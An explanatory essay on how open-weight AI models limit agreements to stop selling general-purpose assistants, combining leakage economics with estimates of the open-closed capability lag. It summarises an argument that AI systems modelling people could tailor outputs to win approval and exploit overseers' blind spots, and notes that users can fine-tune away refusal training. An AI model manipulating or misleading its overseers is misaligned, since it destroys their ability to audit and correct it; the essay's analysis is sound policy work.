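# How open-weight AI models limit agreements to forgo general-purpose assistants

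## The proposal, and the objection from open-weight models

A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI model that converses with people and helps with almost any task. To do this well, it has to predict what its users want, believe and feel. Some AI safety researchers consider that ability dangerous in itself and want more work on restricted systems, which would do only technical work, such as science or engineering, and have as little ability to model people as possible. Under a restriction agreement, developers would commit not to build or sell general-purpose assistants.

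Anyone can already download a capable assistant from the internet, though, and such an agreement would not change that. People who lost ChatGPT might just use one of those instead, in which case the companies that signed would have given up a large business and changed rather little. The strength of this objection depends mostly on facts that one can look up or estimate: how good the downloadable models are, who can run them, whether people would bother, and whether anyone would keep making new ones. It also depends on what the agreement was for, which is easy to leave unstated.

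### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them. Training sets the weights. The program then combines them with whatever the user types to compute a reply. Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing hardware can run the model.

Developers differ in how much of this they hand over. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than a hundred experts helped to prepare, ranks the options by openness. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, people use it through an app, as with the image generator Midjourney v7, or send it requests from their own software through a paid interface, as with Anthropic's Claude 4. OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune GPT-5, which means training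 it a little further on their own examples. In all these cases the weights stay on the company's servers, and the model is closed. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Developers of open-weight models usually withhold the training code and data, and may attach licence conditions, as Meta does, although people often call these models open source. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, likens an open model to a published recipe and a closed one to a restaurant dish. This slightly overstates the openness of most open-weight models, whose weights are more like a dish that anyone can copy for free without learning the recipe. Licence conditions limit use less than one might expect, because the model runs just as well for someone who ignores them.

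A company can switch off a closed model or fix it for every user at once, but it can do neither after an open release. Sites that host the files, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real barrier to casual misuse. But copies survive on private disks and other sites, and anyone with a copy can upload it again. Users can also fine-tune a downloaded model to undo its training to refuse certain requests, so a developer could not avoid the problem by releasing an assistant that declines to discuss personal matters.

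Past releases therefore set a floor on the capability of assistants that would remain available if every closed developer withdrew. New releases can raise that floor, but closed developers cannot lower it. Theft could also raise it, because stolen weights would work as well as released ones, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025.

### Why anyone would give up assistants

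*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, gives the fullest argument for doing without models of people. Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. They use "human model" to mean anything in an AI system that represents what people prefer or approve of, or that imitates how people think and behave.

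Much of their argument is about checking an AI's work. They imagine an advanced AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its operators test it on data for invented cities, and it produces sensible-looking designs with good supporting arguments. The operators must then decide whether to trust it with the real city. If the AI has a lot of information about transit and none about people, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. If it also has information about what people approve of, it could produce a good-looking design either by planning a system that works well or by tailoring the design to win approval. The operators can't easily tell which it has done, because it has learned to satisfy their judgement.

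Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who prepares for a test by practising on past papers instead of studying the subject. As the student's score rises, it becomes a worse guide to what the student knows. The operators have lost an independent audit. A system without human models can still have this problem, because people who keep rejecting designs that look bad and debugging the system that made them will slowly select for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect that pressure to be weaker, since it acts only once per round of debugging.

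Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that human modelling makes failures more dangerous. A system with a good psychological model of its overseers can work out which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will miss. They describe human modelling as "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small error in building a system that understands people could produce one that exploits them. In their toy example, a sign error makes a system pursue the opposite of its objective, which is much less harmful if the objective was about solving puzzles than if it was about what humans want. More speculatively, they worry that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

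One alternative to a general-purpose assistant is the "STEM AI" described in Hubinger (2020), *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. It works on scientific and mathematical problems inside a sandbox (a sealed-off environment), while its developers inspect its internals to make sure it isn't modeling anything outside. Hubinger suggests that this system, applied to problems like protein folding, could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI.

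Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it is not obvious how to put such a system to good use, that even a transit problem contains information about the people who will ride, and that modelling people may be the best way to do well at many tasks. Hubinger adds that a STEM AI could not help to make later AI systems safe, since that work requires thinking about humans. Since they wrote, general-purpose models have become very good at the technical work. The advances on ten major open mathematical problems that OpenAI announced at the start of August 2026 came from an internal version of Astra, which Axios, in *AI's manifesto war* (2026), described as the next major ChatGPT model family. A developer who wants scientific results therefore no longer has an obvious reason to build a separate system for them.

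Neither Kumar and Garrabrant nor Hubinger proposed a restriction agreement. Kumar and Garrabrant gave reasons for caution, without experiments to support them, and asked safety researchers to put more effort into systems without human models. Hubinger compared designs. Asking companies to stop selling assistants goes well beyond what any of them argued.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar-sounding proposal but restricts something else. Its "Scientist AI" has no goals and can only output its best estimates of how probable things are. But it is supposed to separate what is true from what people say, since people lie and make mistakes, and it is hard to see how it could do that without some model of people.

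### The objection in steps

Laid out as an argument, the objection from open-weight models goes like this:

1. Capable open-weight assistants exist, and nobody can withdraw them. (See *How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones* for how capable.)
2. They are good enough for much of what people want from an assistant. (See *How much of today's use open models could serve*.)
3. People can get them and run them, or pay a company that does. (See *What it takes to run a downloaded model, and what the user gets*.)
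4. They will keep improving even if closed developers withdraw. (See *Whether open models would keep improving if closed developers withdrew*.)
5. So restraint by closed developers changes little. (See *How much demand would move to open models, in theory*, *What users did when a closed product was withdrawn* and *How large a lag would make restraint matter*.)

Premise 1 is well supported. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. By that summer, Axios described Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, as having reached the frontier, the level of the most capable publicly available models.

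Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026, gives Premise 2 some support, though it was written for a different purpose. It recommends open-weight models for ordinary jobs, "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems". Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who runs such models, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Still, if a business doesn't need frontier models for most of its work, it could presumably do that work without the companies that make them.

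Premise 4 looks the weakest. Some open developers appear to improve their models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and they would lose a source of those outputs if closed assistants were withdrawn.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. Someone who loses a product may switch to the free alternative or go without. The leakage is the share of the abandoned use that moves to open-weight models, and the premises do not determine how large it is. They also provide no baseline for judging what counts as "little".

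### Four things an agreement might be for

If the aim is for fewer people to use systems that model them, the objection applies fully, because an hour with a downloaded model counts as much as an hour with ChatGPT. The agreement should then be judged by leakage, the share of forgone use that moves to open-weight models. If leakage is nearly total, the agreement has failed.

If the aim is instead delay, perhaps because an assistant could be so persuasive that institutions need time to prepare for it, then the lag matters most. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. If closed developers stop short of the dangerous level and open developers continue at their usual pace, the agreement delays that level by roughly the lag. The delay is longer if open developers had been relying on closed ones. Even if every user moved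 to open models, the delay would be the same.

A developer persuaded by Kumar and Garrabrant might care mainly that the most capable systems contain no model of people, because a system that is better at planning and at finding security flaws could do more harm with such a model than a weaker one could. This developer would not object to millions of people continuing to chat with open-weight assistants, provided that the restricted systems stayed well ahead of those assistants. That condition may be hard to meet, because Kimi K3 is already near the frontier.

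Finally, a company may not want to supply general-purpose assistants itself. The objection barely affects this aim, just as a shopkeeper can reasonably stop selling cigarettes even if the shop next door still sells them. But a company's own earlier open-weight releases might affect it. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, and it would remain the source of those models even if it signed an agreement.

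### The nearest proposals so far

No agreement to forgo general-purpose assistants exists. The closest actual proposals date from the second half of 2026 and concern how fast AI improves and how capable it becomes.

On 28 July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures a day later, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), and 1,324 according to a later account by the programmer Simon Willison. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports the view among experts that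 no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals. The objection from open-weight models is the same, except that it concerns models people can download rather than competing companies.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for limits on the rate of AI progress. According to the ABC News article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he ranked agreements that the US might reach with its adversaries from most to least feasible: a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; testing models before release; and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. His list did not include an agreement to give up a popular consumer product.

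OpenAI followed in November. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the first version of the idea, from Jakub Pachocki, on the 23rd. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, made the case at greater length in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they do not say where the first limit should sit, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

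Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman treat it as a rough measure of intelligence. If the text is ordinary human writing, a limit on perplexity would also limit, mostly by accident, something close to the ability to model people. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that an AI trained on human text and video was much more likely to develop models of humans than one trained in an artificial environment.

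Several reporters describe open weights as an obstacle to such plans. In *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Axios reports a fear among American labs and policymakers that slowing down alone would cede the lead to China, where open-weight models are spreading advanced capabilities beyond any one company's or government's control. Hajdari asks whether Beijing would go along with a slowdown, given that Chinese developers offer downloadable models nearly as good as the American ones and Xi Jinping has been urging other countries to embrace open-source AI. Hall writes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the popularity of these models exposes the limits of safeguards that only the developer controls.

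The companies have been more diplomatic. When OpenAI endorsed the July petition, it named the open-source community among the partners it hoped to work with. Amodei has asked for tighter controls on chips and distillation, but not for a general ban on open weights. In China, Global Times interviewed Chinese analysts for *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) and concluded that the American executives were trying to protect their market dominance.

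These disputes are about the frontier, and an open-weight model has to be close to the frontier to undermine an agreement on the pace of development. Open-weight models would undermine an agreement to forgo general-purpose assistants at a much lower level of capability, because someone who wants company or help with a cover letter doesn't need the most capable model, and last year's may be good enough.

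## How much demand would move to open models, in theory

Economists know a fair amount about what happens when only some sellers hold back, because cartels and climate agreements both have this problem. A restriction agreement differs from both, mostly in ways that make leakage worse.

### Cartels and their fringe

Suppose some firms in an industry form a cartel to push up the price. The other firms, known as the competitive fringe, take the cartel's price as given and produce as much as is profitable at that price. The cartel can sell only what the fringe leaves over, so it must produce less to keep the price high. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) show that when all firms have the same costs, every firm does better than under competition, but a fringe firm always earns more than a cartel member because it gets the same high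 price without cutting its output. Each firm would therefore like the others to form a cartel without it. They quote the economist George Stigler, who wrote that the promoter of a merger can expect firms to encourage it in almost every way except by joining.

This doesn't doom every cartel, because the price falls when a member leaves. If it falls far enough, the member would lose by leaving. d'Aspremont and colleagues call a cartel stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. They prove that a stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite. The proof starts with a cartel of one and adds firms for as long as the next one would gain by joining. When this stops, no outsider would gain by joining, and no member would gain by leaving because the last firm to join gained by doing so.

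The stable cartel can be very small, though. In their worked example, it has exactly three members, no matter how many other firms there are. With ten firms, the example's formulas imply that a cartel of all ten would raise the price by a third, while the stable cartel of three would raise it by about 2%.

Developers who sign a restriction agreement are in a worse position than cartel members, who earn more by selling less. The developers would earn nothing from assistants, so they need another reason to sign, such as the safety worries of Kumar and Garrabrant. The fringe is also more of a threat. In the cartel model, an outside firm fills only part of the gap because its costs rise as it expands, but a file of weights can be copied without expanding a factory.

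### Leakage from carbon markets and oil fields

In climate policy, leakage is the rise in emissions elsewhere that follows when one group of countries cuts its own. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed 25 modelling studies and found an average leakage rate of 27%, with estimates ranging from −8% to 90%. (Leakage can be negative if, for example, the policy leads to cleaner technology that other countries then adopt.) Leakage was nearly five percentage points lower for every additional ten percentage points of the world's emissions that a scheme covered. They also cite an estimate that leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts. The percentages don't apply to AI, but it probably also matters which countries stay outside an AI agreement, since Chinese companies release some of the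 strongest open-weight models.

Restrictions on oil production are a closer comparison, because they hold back a product that other producers also sell. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, derive a simple formula for this case:

leakage = η / (η − ε)

Here, when the price rises by 1%, production rises by η% and the amount people buy changes by ε%, where ε is negative. When one producer withdraws, the price goes up, so other producers pump more and consumers use less. Leakage depends on how strongly producers respond relative to consumers. It is 50% if the two responses are equally strong and 75% if the producers' response is three times as strong.

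Leakage reaches 100% if producers can supply any amount at the current price. Prest and colleagues dismiss this possibility for oil because it would mean that demand never affected the price. For open-weight models, the assumption is a reasonable first approximation, because another copy costs almost nothing and a company that hosts the model can serve more people by renting more servers.

Finding enough servers might take a while, so leakage could start low and grow. Oil shows a similar pattern for a different reason. *Quantifying supply-side climate policies* (Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) models an extra 20-point tax on oil production in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the model, producers elsewhere offset 16–37% of the reduction in the first five years, but 58–82% by the end of the century, because higher prices led them to find and develop new fields.

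The oil formula assumes that one barrel is as good as another, but assistants differ. Someone who loses access to Claude may consider the best open-weight model a poor replacement, and because that model is already free to download, its price can't be cut to attract them. Leakage therefore depends less on supply than on users' second choices.

### When some people would rather go without

In economics, a diversion ratio is the share of customers leaving a product who go to a particular alternative. Conlon and Mortimer (2021) point out in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* that it depends on why the customers left. Only the least attached customers leave after a small price rise, whereas everyone has to take their second choice when a product is withdrawn. This is why Britain's competition authority asks shoppers where they would go if a store closed. Leakage from a restriction agreement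 is the diversion ratio for a withdrawal, with all the closed assistants counted as one product.

In the car sales data that Conlon and Mortimer analyse, the share of departing buyers who end up with no new car is around 30% lower when a car model disappears than when its price rises slightly. If assistants are similar, an estimate based on people who cancel a subscription over a price rise would overstate how many people would give up assistants if theirs were withdrawn.

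A logit model is the simplest way to estimate second choices. In this model, each person assigns a value to every option and picks the one with the highest value. Part of that value is predictable, and the rest is random and independent across options. Given the distribution that logit assumes for the random part, the ratio between any two options' shares doesn't depend on what else is available.

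Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people use closed assistants, 10% use open ones and 30% use none. There are three non-users for every user of an open model. If the closed assistants disappear and that ratio stays the same, 25% of people use open models and 75% use none. Open models have gained 15 of the 60 percentage points that closed developers gave up, so leakage is a quarter. Dividing the open share by everything except the closed share, 10/(100 − 60), gives the same answer.

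The predicted fall in total use, from 70% to 25%, is probably too large. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, uses a standard example about buses to explain why. Suppose half of commuters drive, a quarter take a red bus and a quarter take a blue bus that is identical except for the paint. If the city cancels the red bus, a logit model predicts that two thirds of its passengers will start driving, when in fact they would all take the blue bus.

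Closed and open assistants are a bit like the two buses. Someone who used ChatGPT every day evidently wants an assistant, while many of the 30% who use none may have no use for one. Logit doesn't account for this difference, so it predicts that people who lose a closed assistant will split between open models and no assistant in the same proportions as people who never used a closed one.

A nested logit model corrects for this by putting similar options in a group, or nest, and letting a person's taste for one go along with a taste for the others. A number σ between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the tastes go together. If closed and open assistants share a nest, then with the same starting shares the fraction of people using open models after the withdrawal is

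7^σ / (3 + 7^σ)

The 7 is the ratio of all assistant users to open-model users beforehand, and the 3 is the ratio of non-users to open-model users. When σ is 0, the result is 25%, as before. When σ is 0.5, 47% of people end up on open models, and leakage is 61%. As σ approaches 1, leakage approaches 100%, as with the buses.

So the same market shares are compatible with leakage of a quarter or of nearly everything, depending on how similar people think the products are. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk 2026), a student paper, provides some evidence on this. OpenRouter gives software developers access to many models through one interface. When the price of a product there rose by 1%, use of rival products of the same kind (open or closed) rose by about 0.13% on average, while use of products of the other kind rose by less than 0.01%.

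Open and closed models may be closer substitutes under a restriction agreement than this suggests, because a developer who is unhappy with the price of one closed model can currently move to another, and the agreement would remove that option. The data also can't show how many people would go without, because OpenRouter only records those who use it. Lisk therefore has to assume a size for the whole market, and the leakage estimate depends heavily on that assumption. If the market is twice the observed use, as Lisk assumes, removing every closed product from the demand model gives leakage of about 18%. If it is one and a half times the observed use, which Lisk also tries, leakage is about 30%.

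### When people care only about quality

Perhaps hardly anyone would go without an assistant, because a free one is better than none. If so, the agreement would change how good people's assistants are, and counting users would miss that effect.

Suppose an assistant of quality q is worth θq to a user, where θ measures how much that user cares about quality and is spread evenly across users from 0 to 1. θ might be 0.1 for someone who wants help with a cover letter and close to 1 for a programmer with a difficult bug. Suppose also that the open model is free and, for now, that models cost nothing to run.

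If every closed developer withdraws, everyone they served switches to the open model, because θq is above zero for anybody who cares about quality at all. Leakage is therefore 100%, and the withdrawal doesn't reduce the number of people using assistants. It does keep the best assistants out of use, but how much that achieves depends on how good the open model is.

Now suppose that one developer breaks the agreement and sells its closed assistant at a price p. Let g be the gap in quality between the closed assistant and the open one. The better assistant is worth an extra θg to a user, who buys it if θg is more than p, or in other words if θ is more than p/g. Since θ is spread evenly, a fraction 1 − p/g of people buy, and the defector earns

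p(1 − p/g)

The defector earns the most when p is half of g. At that price, half of all users buy, and the defector earns g/4. If the closed assistant has quality 1 and there is no open model, the defector earns 0.25. If there is an open model of quality 0.8, the gap g is 0.2 and the defector earns 0.05.

The baseline for measuring the agreement's own effect is a market in which one closed developer charges the price that maximizes its profit. Half of the users then have the closed assistant and half have the open one, so average quality is midway between the two. When the closed developer withdraws, everyone has the open one, and average quality falls by half the quality gap, or g/2. The table counts having no assistant as quality zero.

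| Quality of open model (closed = 1) | Defector's earnings | Fall in average quality under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None available | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |

Both columns shrink in proportion to the gap g. This depends little on the starting price. If competition had already pushed the price of closed assistants down to zero, everyone would have been using them, and the fall would be g instead of g/2. It would still be five times smaller with an open model of quality 0.8 than with no open model.

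Better open models therefore make the agreement less useful, but also less profitable to break. Suppose a developer caught selling an assistant would lose 0.1 in fines and reputation. Without open models, it would still come out ahead. With an open model of quality 0.8, it would gain less from selling the assistant than it would lose in penalties. This weakens a claim that people sometimes add to the objection from open-weight models, that no company would keep such a promise while others profit from the market.

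If this is right, new open-weight models should hurt companies that sell closed ones. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) found hints of lower share-price returns for AI-linked American technology firms around the release of open models, but the results were too noisy to be strong evidence.

### Running costs, rivals and trusted brands

Models cost money to run, but this changes little if the cost per user is the same for both kinds and companies compete to host the open one. They do seem to compete: Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found more than 20 companies serving some of the same open models. The open model's price is then close to its running cost, and users still weigh the gap in quality against how much more the defector charges. If running either model costs 0.1 per user and the open one has quality 0.8,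 people with a θ below 0.125 stop using assistants, but they weren't buying the closed one anyway. The defector still earns 0.05, compared with about 0.20 without an open model, so the open model now cuts the temptation by a factor of four instead of five. It also cuts the agreement's effect on average quality by a factor of four and a half.

A difference in running costs matters more. If the open model costs its users 0.1 to run and the closed one costs the defector nothing, the defector's earnings more than double, from 0.05 to about 0.11. If the closed model costs 0.1 and the open one nothing, they drop to about 0.01. When the two models are nearly equal in quality, a modest cost advantage can be worth more than the remaining quality advantage, so a developer with very efficient data centres might be tempted to defect even if the floor were high. Demirer and colleagues found that open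 models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones of the same measured intelligence, which suggests that the companies hosting them aren't at a large cost disadvantage. But the price of a closed model includes the developer's profit, so it isn't a good guide to running costs.

The calculation also assumed a single defector, which would have the market for closed assistants to itself. It might well earn more than it did before the agreement, when it had rivals. The fringe firm also profits from other firms' restraint, but here that restraint removes all of the defector's closed competitors.

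If a second developer with an equally good assistant also breaks the agreement, the two will undercut each other until the price is close to the running cost. Conlon and Mortimer describe the general pattern, in which firms with more similar products compete harder on price. Users then return to closed assistants at low prices, so the agreement fails completely even though neither developer earns much by breaking it.

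Usually the two assistants would differ somewhat. Suppose the defectors' assistants have qualities of 1 and 0.9, the open model has 0.8, running costs are again zero, and each defector sets its best price given what the other charges. The developer of the better assistant earns about 0.033 and the other about 0.004, and together they serve 86% of users. A developer that expects another to defect has less reason to do so itself, and the second defector has very little reason unless the penalty is tiny. So one defection wouldn't necessarily lead to many more, but two companies can mostly undo the agreement.

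Finally, some people may not want an open model, however good it is. They might want a company they can hold responsible, or a name they know. Demirer and colleagues found that open models accounted for less than 30% of use on OpenRouter despite being much cheaper, and concluded that open and closed models differ in ways that intelligence scores don't measure.

Suppose that 30% of people refuse to use open models, and that the rest behave as before. Under the agreement, those who refuse go without, so leakage is no longer total. A defector facing an open model of quality 0.8 could set a low price to attract both groups, and would earn about 0.066. It would earn more, 0.075, by charging 0.5 and selling only to the people who refuse open models, half of whom would buy. A better open model doesn't reduce these earnings, because these customers won't use it. So as open models improve, the temptation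 to defect and the effect of the agreement both stop shrinking. If a closed developer serving these customers withdraws, average quality across everyone falls by 0.15, which is twice what a defector would earn, as in the simple case.

The people in this group trust a company, but it doesn't have to be the one that trained the model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services. If one of them put its own name on an open-weight assistant and offered customer support, many of these people might decide it was good enough.

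## How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones

In the pricing example, a restriction agreement achieved less as the quality gap between closed and open models shrank. Nobody has a good direct measure of that gap, so researchers usually estimate how many months open models lag behind closed ones. Their estimates for 2026 range from less than two months to about ten.

### How to compute a lag

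*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines an open-weight model's lag on a test as D − T, where D is the model's release date and T is the earliest date when any closed model scored at least as well.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) applies this to releases from May 2024 to December 2026, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that combines many tests into one score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. The first closed model to score at least that high, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, came out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. This lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had appeared.

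The lag between open and closed models grows by a day every day and drops when somebody releases a better open model. If each new open model is two months behind when it comes out, and the next one arrives four months later, the lag climbs from two months to six and averages four. Measuring only on release days would therefore give half the lag found by averaging over the year.

The lag also depends on which countries' open models are counted. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, came out on 1 December and was 177 days behind closed models on 3 December. For people who can't or won't use Chinese models, the best available open model would therefore be about three months further behind.

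The gap in scores on a single day is a different measurement from the lag in time, and it is easy to misread because a percentage gap depends on where the scale starts. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced in July 2026 that the performance gap between open models and the top closed ones had narrowed to 3%. On 3 December, the best closed model on Raschka's index scored 368, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was about 8% behind. If Artificial Analysis added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would fall to about 2%, but the lag would still be 93 days.

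*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) defines the forward-looking gap as the time open models will take to match today's best closed model, which neither measurement estimates. If open and closed models improved steadily at the same speed, this gap would equal the ordinary, backward-looking lag. It is longer when closed models have just made a jump or are improving faster. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was about five months behind on one index. But on the trend at the time, Chinese models would not match Claude Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched it.

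This forecast now looks a little pessimistic. scaling01 rated Mythos Preview about level with Claude Fable 5, and on Raschka's index Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Fable 5 by early November. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), made in the middle of the year, was too optimistic. It extended a line through past lags on another Artificial Analysis index and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. Raschka counted a lag of 93 days on that date.

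### The main estimates

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index that puts models and tests on a common scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes this kind of method, which uses all the scores together to estimate each model's capability and each test's difficulty. Two models can then be compared even if they have no test in common.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open models had been three months behind on average since January 2023. In May 2026, it put the average for that year at four months, or 8 points on the index. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model available and looks for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is generous because an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of random resamples of the data. If the open model's estimated score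 must be higher, the lag is six months.

The score gap suggests that the lag is closer to six months than four. The frontier on this index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a gap of 8 points should take about seven months to close.

A 2026 forum study used 17 separate benchmarks instead of one index. For each benchmark, it measured the time from when a closed model first passed a given score, such as 50%, to when an open model did. Open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions.

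CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro on software engineering, science, mathematics, abstract reasoning and cybersecurity. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

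Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. The estimate comes from trends Mozilla fitted to open and closed models in data from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete.

Three separate estimates put the lag in cybersecurity at between four and seven months. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks and some simulated attacks on whole networks, and concluded that the best open models were four to seven months behind. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research.

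| Source | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks, mostly software | 4.4 months |
| Forum study, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Forum study, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
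| CAISI, May 2026 | Five technical fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

Developers might train a model on tasks very similar to the questions in a public test, or fail to remove the questions themselves from the training data. The model's score then overstates how good it is at anything else, much as in Kumar and Garrabrant's example of the student who studies past papers. Closed developers can do this too, but Epoch thinks open developers probably do it more aggressively.

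The clearest evidence is from DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it appeared to be about two months behind closed models. CAISI, which had committed to its own list of benchmarks before seeing any results, found a lag of eight months. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

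Some of that contrast would exist even if nobody had practised. When every good model scores above 90% on a test, their scores can't differ by much, and GPQA Diamond is nearly at that point. But CAISI found a similar pattern for GLM-5.2 in software engineering alone. The model scored 12 points below Claude Opus 4.8 on a public benchmark and 19 points below it on PortBench, although its developer, Z.ai, had placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's.

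Private tests can also be unfair to open models. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the developer's servers and use another company's, which may run the model slightly wrong. CAISI ruled this out by running DeepSeek V4 Pro itself and reproducing one of the developer's published scores. It still found a lag of eight months, so errors in running the models are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

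The indexes also mix skills in different proportions. scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. Raschka estimated a lag of 95 days, using a third index and counting from the day the weights were released. scaling01 noted that agent tasks (in which the model takes many steps by itself) and short programming problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index's weight. Moonshot's benchmarks for Kimi K3 also mostly covered agents, programming and images, and none tested serious mathematics or long documents.

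A model can therefore rank near the top of a general index and still lag well behind at something important. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to between 28 and 29. On another test, with 41 software flaws to exploit, the best models gained full control of the target about 20 times, and Kimi K3 never did.

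Results can vary even within cybersecurity. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known security flaws. Two months later, Epoch placed the same model six to seven months behind on cybersecurity as a whole. AISI gives a range of four to seven months because GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the long network attacks, though AISI considers the network attack result weaker because it comes from fewer tests.

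All of these lags start from a closed model's public release, when the developer may already have had it for months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, and they estimate about 114 days between the end of training for Mythos and the release of Fable 5. Counting from the end of training would add several months to most estimates.

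For an agreement about what the public can use, the public release date is still the right one, because people can only lose assistants they had access to. The longer lag matters to a developer who worries about the most capable systems in existence.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

AISI thinks the lag is shrinking in cybersecurity, where it had found that open models released in the first nine months of 2025 were six to ten months behind. Cloutier and colleagues think it is shrinking in general. They divide recent history into eras of early scaling, reasoning models and agents, and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. They find that this time roughly halved with each new era, and that it was about eight and a half months for reasoning models and about five for agents.

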